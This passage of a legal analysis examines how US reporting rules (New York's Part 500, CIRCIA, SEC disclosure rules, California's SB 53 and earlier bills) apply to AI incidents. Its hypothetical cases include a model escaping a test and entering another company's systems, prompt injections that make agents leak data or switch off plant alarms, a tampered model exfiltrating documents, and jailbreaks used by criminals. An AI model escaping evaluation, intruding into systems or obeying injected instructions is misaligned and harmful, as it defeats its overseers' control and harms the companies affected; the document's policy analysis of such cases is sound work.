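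New York's frontier AI law places a new office in the Department, which has also issued several letters on AI and cybersecurity. The first, in October 2024, covered criminals' use of AI and the dangers of a company's own AI systems. Its examples included deepfakes that impersonate people and faster versions of familiar attacks, according to PropertyCasualty360's *New York industry guidance on AI-related cybersecurity risks* (2024). Global Relay's *NYDFS publishes industry letter on cybersecurity risk arising from AI* notes that the letter helped companies meet existing obligations and added no new ones.

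The Department took the same approach in later letters. Its October 2025 guidance on vendors listed AI among the services that companies increasingly outsource, according to Jones Day's *NY Department of Financial Services Signals Increased Scrutiny of Third-Party Technology Risk* (2025). The guidance warned banks that they could not delegate responsibility for complying with Part 500 to vendors, as American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* reported. In May 2026 the Department addressed frontier models that may make it much faster to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and told companies to check whether their existing security programs were still adequate, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026).

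On 10 September 2026 the Department published guidance on the scope, frequency and use of risk assessments, as described in MLex's *New York DFS issues new cybersecurity guidance on risk assessments* (2026). Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that the launch of a powerful new AI model can require a company to update its assessment. This duty comes from Part 500, which requires companies to review their assessments at least once a year and whenever a change in business or technology materially changes their cyber risk.

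A dangerous capability can therefore create a legal duty before anyone has misused it. If a developer releases a model that can break into corporate networks unaided, a bank may have to reconsider its defenses that same month. The duty falls on the bank, which can assess only the risks it knows about. The duty does not require the developer to disclose a capability its testers have found in an unreleased model.

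The bank keeps the updated assessment and must give it to the Department only if the Department asks for it. Each April the bank must certify that it materially complied with Part 500 in the previous year, or admit that it did not. According to Cooley's *NYDFS Refresher Series*, the 2026 certification was the first to cover all of the 2023 amendments, which the Department had phased in over two years.

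A good assessment can still show how far one flaw would spread. Regulators want companies to find where several critical functions depend on a single provider, as Pape reported in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (2026). A bank that uses the same model for fraud checks, customer service and writing code might find that one prompt injection works against all three.

The Department warned banks about a vulnerability in IT software, not an AI model. It later acknowledged that the flaw had affected some of the companies it oversees, according to Pape's *New York bank regulator says vendor flaw hit its firms* (2026). Such a warning gives every company that uses the product a reason to look for the flaw and fix it. But a company has to notify the Department only if someone attacks it through the flaw and the attack meets one of Part 500's three conditions.

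## CIRCIA, 2022 to 2026: critical infrastructure and compromised AI models

Bank supervisors collect incident reports to protect banks, so those reports may not help a hospital or water utility that the same attackers target next. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 to bring together reports from 16 critical sectors, including energy, water, health care and information technology. The reports would go to CISA, which could then recognize separate intrusions as one campaign and warn the next targets. Until then the government had relied on companies to volunteer this information, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

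Much of the pressure for the law came from attacks that reached many organizations through one supplier. Attackers had hidden malware in genuine updates to SolarWinds' Orion software, and others had compromised Kaseya, which manages IT for other businesses. A developer that rents out its AI model to thousands of businesses is the same kind of supplier.

### A final rule still under review

The Act left CISA to decide who must report and what counts as a serious incident. In April 2024, CISA published a proposed rule covering both, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The Act required a final rule within 18 months, by October 2025. CISA missed that deadline and moved its target to May 2026, then to September. SC Media reported that a shutdown of CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, was one cause of the delay.

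The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Such a review can take up to 90 days, so it could last until the end of December. No duty under CIRCIA applies yet, and only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organizations may do so voluntarily.

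The text under review is not public. According to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, published by the law firm Wiley in October 2026, it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal. CISA has little room to change the reporting deadlines, two of the exclusions, or the requirement that an incident do actual damage, because Congress wrote them into the Act. It has more freedom over which companies must report, and it may also raise the level of damage that triggers a report.

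### From cyber incident to covered cyber incident

The proposal starts with a broad term, "cyber incident", and narrows it twice. The term follows the general federal definition of an incident, which requires a lack of lawful authority, except that imminent danger to a system or its information is not enough. The servers that run an AI model count as an information system. The definition does not mention an attacker or a motive, so an intrusion by an AI agent that nobody directed can qualify.

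A jailbreak fits this definition poorly. The person who jailbreaks a chatbot usually has a valid account, alters nothing on the developer's servers and leaves the service running for everyone else. The best argument for including jailbreaks is that they breach confidentiality, which CISA, borrowing from NIST, takes to mean preserving authorized restrictions on access to information and its disclosure. A developer that trains its model to withhold a nerve agent recipe has arguably set such a restriction, and a jailbreak bypasses it.

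However, CISA's examples of lost confidentiality involve stolen credentials, intruders and copied data, not a model writing something its developer forbade. The proposal also defines "cybersecurity threat" to exclude conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. The reporting trigger doesn't use that term, but the exclusion suggests that CISA did not have in mind account holders who misuse a product.

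A cyber incident is "substantial" if it leads to at least one of four impacts:

1. a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's information system or network
2. a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operational systems and processes
3. a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods or services
4. unauthorized access to its systems or nonpublic information through a compromised cloud provider, managed service provider or other data host, or through a supply chain compromise

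A "covered cyber incident", the event a company must report, is simply a substantial cyber incident that happens to a covered entity.

Whether a loss under the first impact is substantial depends on factors such as the type and volume of data and how long the problem lasted. CISA would typically count a large data breach, an intruder's persistent access to a system, or an attack that keeps customers out for an extended period. Brief access can be enough if the intruder reached something valuable, such as administrators' credentials. A public website going down for a few minutes would normally not qualify.

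The second impact comes closest to covering a near miss. CISA's examples include an incident that noticeably increases the potential for a release of hazardous material at a water plant. Suppose an AI agent helps run the plant, and an attacker's hidden instructions make it switch off the alarms on a chlorine tank. The operator would probably have to report this even if staff noticed within minutes and no chlorine escaped. If the agent had not followed the instructions, the operator would not have to report the attack, because it would have changed nothing at the plant.

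The definition of the third impact doesn't include a word like "substantial", but CISA interprets it as if it did, so minor disruptions usually don't count. An attack that took a developer's hosted model offline for a day probably would. So would a ransomware attack on a medical records company that left a hospital unable to operate. The hospital would have to report that attack even though the attackers never accessed its own computers.

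### Access through a compromised model

CISA deliberately set no minimum severity for the fourth impact. An intrusion through a shared supplier may do little harm at any one company but a great deal across the country, so the agency wants to know how far it has spread.

The Drift theft of August 2025 shows how much CIRCIA differs from a breach law. Many victims lost only business contact details, which California's law does not protect, but CIRCIA would cover any nonpublic information the thieves reached through Drift. If CIRCIA's reporting rule had been in force, every covered entity among the victims would have had to report, and CISA could have seen the pattern within days.

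An AI model can be the compromised part of a supply chain. Suppose intruders tamper with a downloadable model on the site that distributes it, and a power company then uses the model in an assistant that secretly sends the intruders internal documents. The power company would have to report the access, even if the intruders got only a few documents. If its staff discovered the tampering before running the model, the company would not have to report anything. The model's publisher might have to report separately, since someone altered its files without authority, but only if it is a covered entity and the loss of integrity is substantial.

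A weakness that the developer left in the model by accident is harder to classify. The proposal defines a supply chain compromise as a cyber incident within the supply chain, and poor training is not an incident. If the company runs the flawed model on its own computers, a leak would have to qualify under one of the first three impacts. If the model is a cloud service, the leak could also qualify under the fourth, because CISA includes access gained by exploiting a vulnerability in a provider's cloud service. If two companies lost the same documents to the same prompt injection, only the one using the cloud service might have to report.

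### Why unexploited flaws stay out

CISA considered whether the Act would let it require broader reporting. It noted that some other reporting rules cover potential harm, or even the discovery of a vulnerability, and saw good reasons both for that approach and for covering only actual harm. But it concluded that the Act lets it raise the reporting threshold, not lower it, because the Act says that a reportable incident must "require the occurrence of" one of the listed harms. A final rule requiring reports of unexploited jailbreaks would therefore probably need a new act of Congress.

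For the same reason, companies would not have to report attacks that their defenses stopped. CISA's examples are blocked phishing emails and failed attempts to gain access. The same would apply to a prompt injection that a filter catches and to failed jailbreak attempts, however many there are.

### Exclusions for invited attacks

Three kinds of event do not count as substantial cyber incidents, however much damage they do. Congress required two of these exclusions. CISA added the third, for lawful activity by US government bodies, such as a police search under a warrant.

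The exclusion that matters most for AI testing covers an incident that someone causes in good faith "in response to a specific request by the owner or operator" of the system. If a developer hires a security firm to attack its network and the firm accidentally takes down the service for a day, the developer does not have to report the outage. A bug bounty that invites attacks on a named system probably counts as a request too. The wording does not cover a researcher who breaks in uninvited and only then contacts the company, even one acting in good faith.

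The request must come from whoever owns or operates the affected system. A developer can authorize an attack on its own model, but not on a customer's files or a third party's network. This limit matters because AI agents under test often have tools that can reach other people's computers.

The remaining exclusion covers threats to disrupt a system as a means of extortion. If a gang threatens to take a developer's service offline but never does, the threat alone is not a covered incident. But if the developer pays, it must report the payment, because the proposal requires covered entities to report ransom payments even when the attack was not a covered cyber incident.

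### Whether AI developers are covered entities

A covered entity must belong to one of the 16 critical sectors and meet either a size test or a sector-specific test. The proposed criteria do not mention AI developers. A company that sells software and online services would ordinarily belong to the information technology sector, so a company that sells access to a model probably would too.

A company passes the size test if it exceeds the Small Business Administration's small-business limit for its industry. For software publishers, that limit is in the tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. The developer in the six test cases has revenue above $500 million, so it would be a covered entity on size alone.

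Smaller developers could qualify under the criteria for information technology. One criterion covers any company that knowingly provides software or services to the federal government, so a start-up that sold its model to a single agency would meet it. Another covers companies that develop and still sell, license or maintain software with certain attributes, including "direct or privileged access to networking or computing resources". A coding agent that runs commands on its user's computer plausibly fits, but a chatbot that only writes text probably does not.

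CISA may drop the size test. Many speakers at its June 2026 town halls asked it to do so, according to *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026). Others warned that the definition of an incident would flood the agency with reports of little value. CISA did not promise to change either, but it repeatedly asked speakers for exact wording and objective criteria. Fein and colleagues took this as a sign that it was considering targeted clarifications, and they expected the requirements to stay much the same overall.

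Dropping the size test would make less difference to the largest AI developers than to many other companies. Developers that sell to federal agencies, or whose agents have privileged access to computers, would remain covered entities. A developer with a popular consumer chatbot and no government customers could no longer be covered, and it would then have no duty under CIRCIA to report even the theft of its model weights.

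### Who would report in the six test cases

The table applies the proposal as CISA published it and assumes that every company involved is a covered entity.

| Test case | Type of event | Who reports to CISA |
|---|---|---|
| Privately reported jailbreak | Flaw with no attack | Nobody |
| Dangerous capability found in testing | Flaw with no attack | Nobody |
| Stolen weights | Attack on the model's developer | The developer |
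| Data leak by prompt injection | Attack on the model | The customer using the assistant |
| Jailbreak used by criminals | Attack on others using the model | The companies attacked |
| Model escaping a test | Intrusion by the model itself | The company it entered, if the impact was substantial |

The two flaws fall outside the definition for slightly different reasons. The researcher who reported the jailbreak did make the model misbehave, but the developer lost no data and its service kept running. The dangerous capability is even further from the definition, because the developer's own testers found it with permission. The harm either flaw could do later is irrelevant, even if the capability would let a criminal shut down a power grid.

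The stolen weights are the clearest case for a report. The intruders were in the developer's network without authority and copied what may be its most valuable file, which is a meaningful exfiltration of data. CIRCIA would cover this theft even though they took no customer records and nobody has misused the copy. State breach laws depend on personal information and the bank rules depend on harm to a bank, so neither clearly covers it.

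In the data leak, the customer's duty depends partly on where the assistant runs. If the assistant is a cloud service, the outsider reached nonpublic information by exploiting a flaw in that service, so the fourth impact applies regardless of the number of records. If the customer runs the assistant on its own systems, the customer must decide whether the exposure of 3,000 people's Social Security numbers is a substantial loss of confidentiality. It probably is, though CISA sets no numerical threshold.

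The developer would not have to report the leak merely because its model was at fault. Under the proposal, a provider reports only if it is a covered entity and suffers a substantial impact itself. A leak at one customer would not amount to a disruption of the developer's own business, but the combined effect could if the same injection hit so many customers that the developer had to suspend its service.

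In the case of the criminals' jailbreak, the companies that must report may know less than the AI developer. Each of the dozen victims would describe its own intrusion and any ransom it paid, probably without knowing that the gang had used an AI model. The developer's monitoring staff could connect the gang's accounts to several victims, but the developer need not report because the gang never entered its computers or interrupted its service. CISA might work out from the victims' reports that they faced the same attackers, but it would not necessarily learn which model the gang had used or that the jailbreak still worked.

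The escaped model's intrusion is a cyber incident at the company it entered, because the company did not permit it. The exclusion for invited attacks doesn't apply, because the developer, not the company, asked the evaluator to run a test. Whether the company must report depends on what the model read and how long it had access. Several days of repairs would not by themselves require a report if the business ran normally throughout. The fourth impact doesn't apply, because the model did not get in through one of the company's suppliers.

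Neither the evaluator nor the developer would have to report that intrusion to CISA, and CIRCIA would not require them to tell the company. If neither told the company, it might never learn that it had something to report.

### Seventy-two hours from reasonable belief

A covered entity would have 72 hours to report, starting when it reasonably believes that a covered cyber incident has occurred. The 72 hours can start earlier than under New York's Part 500, which counts them from when the company determines that an incident has occurred. Under CIRCIA, the company need not confirm the cause first. CISA argued that it could not warn other targets in time if companies waited until they were sure that someone had acted unlawfully.

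This matters for AI agents, whose mistakes can look like attacks. Suppose an agent deletes a logistics company's delivery schedule and halts its deliveries. If the company knows that the agent made a mistake while using permissions it had been given, the company can argue that nothing happened without lawful authority and that no report is due. If the company doesn't know whether the cause was a mistake or a prompt injection, but reasonably believes that an attacker may have been responsible, it must report within 72 hours.

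Ransom payments must be reported sooner, within 24 hours of payment. Suppose the developer whose weights were stolen reasonably concludes at noon on Monday that the thieves have copied them.

- The report on the theft is due by noon on Thursday.
- If the developer pays the thieves at noon on Tuesday to keep the weights secret, it may cover the theft and the payment in one joint report, also due by noon on Thursday.
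- If it reports the theft on Tuesday and pays at noon on Friday, it must send a supplemental report by noon on Saturday.

The company must file other supplemental reports promptly whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over. It must also keep the relevant logs, messages from the attackers and forensic reports for at least two years after its last required report.

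The first report must describe any vulnerability the attackers exploited, including the product and version, as far as the company knows. A report on a prompt injection would therefore give CISA the name of the model and an account of how the attack worked. According to Fein and colleagues, speakers at the town halls worried about storing so much detail on unfixed weaknesses in one place. CISA acknowledged the concern and invited suggestions for trimming the reports.

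A company that has reported an incident to another federal agency does not have to report it again to CISA if the two reports would be substantially similar and the agency has an agreement with CISA. The exception does not cover reports to state offices. The proposal did not identify any existing rule that would qualify. Speakers asked CISA to recognize several, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rules for listed companies. In September 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

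### Protection for those who report

Victims have little reason to tell the government about their failings if regulators or plaintiffs can use the information against them. CIRCIA reports are therefore exempt from federal and state freedom of information laws. Filing one doesn't waive trade secret protection or legal privilege, and nobody can sue a company just for filing it. Courts can't admit the report as evidence, and opponents in a lawsuit can't demand drafts the company wrote solely to prepare it.

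Federal, state and local authorities generally may not regulate or penalize a company based on information they obtained only from its report to CISA. This limit does not apply to authorities that accept a CISA filing in place of a report under their own rules. Agencies may also use the reports when writing cybersecurity regulations. Federal agencies can use a report to identify a vulnerability, respond to a threat of death or serious harm, or prosecute certain crimes. CISA could therefore warn other users of a model about an attack that works against it.

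The protection covers only the report. If a developer told CISA about its stolen weights and CISA passed the report to California, the state could not build an enforcement case on that report alone. It could still act on the same facts if it learned them from a whistleblower or a newspaper. Litigants can also still seek the developer's original logs and emails through discovery.

If CISA has reason to believe that a company has failed to report, it can request information from the company. If the response is late or inadequate, CISA can issue a subpoena as soon as 72 hours after serving the request. The proposal sets no fine for failing to report, but a court can punish a company for contempt if it defies the subpoena. Information provided under a subpoena has none of the protections given to a report, and CISA may pass it to prosecutors or regulators.

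## SEC disclosure since 2023: when a model flaw becomes material

CIRCIA reports are confidential, so investors cannot use them to decide whether to buy a company's shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has its own disclosure rule for companies with publicly traded securities. Whether a company must disclose an incident under this rule depends on how much the incident matters to investors, which can differ greatly from how dangerous it is to the public.

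### Four business days to file

Public companies use Form 8-K to announce significant events between their regular reports. In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05 to the form, for material cybersecurity incidents, and companies began filing under it that December. They must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) concluded that companies were still disclosing too little about cybersecurity, despite its earlier guidance.

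A company has four business days to file from when it determines that an incident is material, not from when it discovers the incident. If it decides this on a Thursday, the filing is normally due the following Wednesday. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay". Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* explains that an ongoing investigation does not justify putting off the report. Two of the SEC's examples of unreasonable delay, given in Gibson Dunn (2023), are postponing the responsible committee's meeting past the time its members could normally convene and revising internal procedures to support a later decision.

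If the company lacks some of the required facts, it files what it has and amends the form later. Attackers can read the filing as soon as investors can, but the company may withhold technical detail that would impede its response. The US Attorney General can also delay a filing that would endanger national security or public safety.

### Material to whom

Information is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding whether to invest, or if it would significantly change the "total mix" of available information. The test comes from Supreme Court cases, and the SEC wants companies to resolve doubts in favor of investors.

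Whether an incident is material depends on the company as well as the incident. A lawyer said in Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026) that a ransomware attack may not be material to a company with the size and finances to withstand it. An incident that cost $100 million would equal a sixth of annual revenue for a developer with sales of $600 million, but about 0.03% for Google's parent, Alphabet, which had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024. Lost customers or lawsuits can also make an incident material.

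The theft of a model's weights would almost certainly be material to a developer whose main product is that model. The thief could sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. According to Gibson Dunn, a company should not delay deciding whether an incident is material when it knows that intruders have taken large quantities of particularly important data. The developer could therefore have to announce the theft before it knew who was responsible.

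The jailbreak used by criminals is different because other companies lost the $20 million. The developer's investors might still care, for example if the government restricted the model or large customers left. But Item 1.05 applies only if the event was also a "cybersecurity incident", which is doubtful for most jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks under Item 106

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the non-financial parts of company filings, defines a cybersecurity incident as an unauthorized occurrence, or a series of related ones, "on or conducted through" the company's information systems (eCFR, *§ 229.106 (Item 106) Cybersecurity*). The incident must jeopardize the confidentiality, integrity or availability of those systems or the information in them.

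Suppose a customer with an ordinary paid account jailbreaks a chatbot and gets it to write malware. This is an occurrence on the developer's systems, and it is arguably unauthorized. The customer has a valid login but isn't allowed to use the account for this, and "unauthorized" in the definition describes the occurrence rather than the person's access.

The word "jeopardizes" is hard to apply here. The malware may endanger other people's computers, but the developer's servers keep running and nobody has accessed its files. One could argue that the developer lost control of information it wanted the model to withhold, but that argument is no stronger than it is under CIRCIA. So an ordinary jailbreak is probably not a cybersecurity incident. A jailbreak that exposed other customers' chats, or made an agent run commands on the developer's own servers, probably would be.

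The SEC's definition of an incident in Item 106 is wider than CIRCIA's in one respect, because it does not require actual damage. Hunton's *SEC Finalizes Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* observes that the SEC's definition hinges on "jeopardizes", a word that also appears in CIRCIA's definition of a cyber incident. If intruders reached the storage holding a model's weights but staff disconnected them before they copied anything, the near miss could still be an incident under Item 106, though investors might not consider it important.

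The privately reported jailbreak and the dangerous capability found in testing do not meet the definition. The testers did not endanger the developer's systems or data in either case, and finding a weakness, even a serious one, is not in itself an unauthorized occurrence.

### Models that act on their own

An accident can count as an incident under the SEC's rule. Casey's *SEC Disclosure Rule Covers Accidental Data Loss* quotes the SEC's view that "an accidental occurrence is an unauthorized occurrence", even with no confirmed malicious activity. The SEC's example is a company that accidentally exposes its customers' data.

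By the same reasoning, the AI agent that mistakenly deletes a logistics company's delivery schedule could cause a cybersecurity incident. The company's best argument under CIRCIA is that the agent was using permissions it had been given, but that argument is weaker under Item 106. If the resulting stoppage was material, a public company would probably have to file an 8-K even though nobody attacked it.

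The definition fits less well when a model harms someone else. When the model escaped a test, its intrusion was an incident at the unrelated company, which would have to consider whether it was material. The developer has a good argument that it had no incident of its own, because the definition requires a danger to the filing company's systems or the information in them, and the model read another company's files. If the model had also changed records on the developer's servers, the developer would have to assess whether that change was material.

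A prompt injection can be an incident at two companies, because "information systems" include those a company uses or owns. If the assistant in the data leak ran on the developer's servers, both the customer and the developer could have had an incident. A leak of three thousand Social Security numbers would rarely be material to a large company. But the definition of an incident includes a "series of related unauthorized occurrences", so a developer might have to consider the combined effect if attackers used the same injection against hundreds of its customers.

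### Which AI developers file with the SEC

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models and, as public companies, file with the SEC. They judge materiality for the company as a whole, so Alphabet may have no duty to disclose an incident at Google DeepMind that would be material to a stand-alone developer.

Anthropic published its registration statement for an initial public offering (Form S-1) in October 2026. A company becomes subject to Item 1.05 when its registration takes effect, not when it files the S-1, but it must keep the S-1 free of material misstatements while it is selling shares. A developer that remains private has no duty to file Form 8-K, even if public companies own large stakes in it.

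The SEC's disclosure rules also cover public companies that use AI models but don't develop them. If a publicly traded bank uses a privately held AI supplier, investors may learn of an attack on the supplier only when the bank decides that its own losses are material.

### Choosing between Items 1.05 and 8.01

Companies can also announce an incident under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, a voluntary category for other events they think investors should know about. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, encouraged companies to use it for incidents they had not found to be material. He warned that investors could not easily tell which incidents mattered if companies also put minor ones under Item 1.05.

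A company that reports an incident under Item 8.01 must still assess whether it is material. If the company later finds that it is, it has four business days from that finding to file under Item 1.05. From December 2023 to early 2025, 54 companies made 80 Form 8-K filings about cybersecurity incidents, only 26 of them under Item 1.05, according to ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*.

A developer could also use Item 8.01 to tell investors about a serious jailbreak, since the event does not have to meet the definition in Item 106. But the developer can also say nothing or publish a blog post instead.

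### Flaws in annual reports and risk factors

An unexploited flaw is more likely to appear in a company's regular filings than in an 8-K. The table compares the main routes.

| Route | Timing | Could it cover a flaw nobody has exploited? |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Four business days after finding an incident material | No |
| Form 8-K, Item 8.01 | When the company chooses | Yes, voluntarily |
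| Item 106 disclosure | Annual report | Yes, if a material effect is reasonably likely |
| Risk factors | Share offerings and annual reports, with quarterly updates | Yes, if the risk is material |

Under Item 106, a company must state whether risks from "cybersecurity threats" have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. A threat is a potential unauthorized occurrence that may harm the company's systems or data, so the rule can apply before any attack. If a developer knows that its main product has a prompt-injection flaw it cannot fix, and expects attackers to find it, it may have to describe that risk in its next annual report, though not the method of attack. A jailbreak that only produces dangerous text is harder to classify as a cybersecurity threat, because it does not threaten the developer's own systems or data.

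A filing's risk factors describe what makes an investment risky. Besides cybersecurity, they can cover jailbreaks, dangerous capabilities or a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Anthropic's S-1 has 93 pages of risk factors, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

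Investors learn little about particular flaws from warnings this broad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the filing plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Risk factors in general have this problem. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government said it would be easy to draft a risk factor that applied to 95% of companies, but that it would not tell an investor much.

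A flaw can also appear in a filing because of its consequences. If a developer withdrew a model after a jailbreak and lost a tenth of its sales, it would have to explain the fall in its discussion of results. If victims brought a major lawsuit, the company might have to list it under legal proceedings.

### Risks that have already happened

Securities law forbids misleading statements on material points, including statements that mislead because of what they omit. If a company says "attackers could bypass our safeguards" when it knows that someone already has in a way that matters, the sentence may be a half-truth, because most readers will infer that this hasn't happened. The law does not forbid silence in general, and the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under the SEC's main antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b).

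Failing to disclose a flaw can lead to a shareholder lawsuit even if the flaw has no known victims. In March 2018 Google found and fixed a bug in its social network, Google+, that had exposed private profile data to outside app developers. It found no evidence that anyone had misused the data. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those statements, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

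The SEC has brought similar cases. In October 2024, the technology company Unisys agreed to pay $4 million after the SEC found that the company had described cyber risks as hypothetical even though it knew of two intrusions.

AI developers can largely avoid this problem without revealing any working attack. They can state that users have bypassed their safeguards and will probably do so again, which is true of practically every model. They would need to be more specific if a particular jailbreak had already caused material harm to their business.

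### What SolarWinds means for claims about safeguards

AI developers also make many claims about their safeguards outside their SEC filings, in reports on new models, safety policies and blog posts, all of which investors can read.

The SEC tested how far such claims can create liability when it sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer in October 2023, after an attack that hid malware in the company's Orion updates. It was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against someone in that job. According to *SEC Enforcement* (2025), the suit challenged SolarWinds' "hypothetical risk factor" disclosures, its public statements about its security and its 8-K about the attack.

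In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. Tannenbaum and Rudawski (2025) explain in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that he found the company's statements in press releases, blog posts and podcasts too vague for investors to rely on. He also refused to judge the company's 8-K with hindsight, since SolarWinds was still investigating when it filed. The SEC's surviving claims concerned a statement on the company's website about its passwords and access controls. SolarWinds had written it for customers, but the judge considered it part of the total mix of information available to investors.

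A developer's promise to "take safety seriously" would probably be too vague to support an investor lawsuit, but a claim that its filters stop 95% of jailbreaks is specific enough to check. If the developer kept giving customers that figure after learning of a universal jailbreak that defeated the filters, investors could argue that they had been misled. They would still have to show that the gap between the filters' claimed and actual performance was material and, for a fraud claim, that the developer had misled them knowingly or recklessly.

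The SEC dropped the rest of the SolarWinds case in November 2025, after acknowledging that SolarWinds had followed many of the practices it described. The SEC cautioned that the dismissal "does not necessarily reflect" its position on other cases, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*. Tannenbaum and Rudawski expect the SEC to concentrate on serious misstatements that harm investors. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that in November 2026 the SEC's head of enforcement said its lawyers were looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Shareholders can also sue, whatever the SEC's priorities.

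### Attempts to repeal Item 1.05

Five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05, according to LexBlog. In April 2026 they asked it to rescind Item 106 as well, or at least to narrow both items and protect companies that make forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

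SEC Chairman Paul Atkins wants shorter company filings. The SEC planned to propose changes to Regulation S-K in the autumn of 2026, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cybersecurity and risk factors among the possible topics. The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform*, a proposal published in November 2026, concerned executives' pay and would not change Item 106. Even if the SEC proposed changes to the cybersecurity rules before the end of 2026, they would be unlikely to take effect before the middle of 2027.

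One idea, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*, is a general rule that companies may omit immaterial information even when a specific item calls for it. This would hardly affect Item 1.05, which already covers only material incidents. Repealing Item 1.05 would matter much more, because a public company whose model weights had been stolen would no longer have a four-day deadline for telling investors about the theft, though it would still have to avoid misleading them.

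## California's SB 53: from broad drafts to a narrow definition, 2024 to 2025

The older reporting laws cover leaked data, interrupted services and losses to investors, so they apply to a flaw in an AI model only when it causes one of these. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first US law to make developers report safety incidents involving the most powerful AI models. It mostly requires reports of harm, whereas two earlier bills, one in California and one in New York, would have required reports of some failed safeguards.

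### Safety incidents under SB 1047 and the RAISE bill

California's legislature first tried in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Developers would have had to report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state's Attorney General. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), this meant an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways:

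1. The model autonomously does something other than what a user requested.
2. Someone steals, misuses, leaks or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, or the weights escape.
3. Technical or administrative controls fail critically.
4. Someone uses the model without authorization to cause a critical harm or materially enable one.

A "critical harm" meant a disaster such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

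New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) bill in June 2025. *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Assembly, 2025) had almost the same list but was wider in some respects. Unauthorized use of a model could count whatever the user's purpose. An incident could also count without increasing the risk of critical harm, as long as it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk". But the bill's threshold for critical harm was higher, at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.

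### Whether a serious jailbreak would have counted

Suppose the researcher in the privately reported jailbreak case got the model to give expert help with a biological weapon. The model's filters and refusal training are technical controls, so a method that defeats them on almost any request would probably count as a "critical failure", though neither bill defined the phrase. The researcher also ran the attack on a particular day, so there was an event to report as well as a weakness.

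It is harder to say whether the risk had increased. Under SB 1047, the developer could have argued that it hadn't, because the weakness had been there all along and the only person to find it had told the developer. The state could have replied that the incident was the failure of the controls, and that a model is more dangerous when its controls don't work. The RAISE bill largely avoided this dispute, because a successful jailbreak is evidence that the risk is higher than the developer had assumed, even if the researcher endangered nobody. The RAISE bill would probably have required a report, and SB 1047 might have.

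The researcher could also have triggered the RAISE bill's reporting requirement by breaking the developer's terms of use, because the use would then be unauthorized. That would not have been enough under SB 1047, because the researcher did not cause or enable a critical harm. If the developer had invited the attack through a bug bounty, the use would have been authorized, but the developer could still have had to report the incident because its controls failed.

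Neither bill would have covered every jailbreak. Making a chatbot swear, for example, has nothing to do with mass casualties. SB 1047 also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Still, a developer that confirmed several serious jailbreaks in a month might have had to report each one within 72 hours.

### From the veto to the signed law

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous (quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*).

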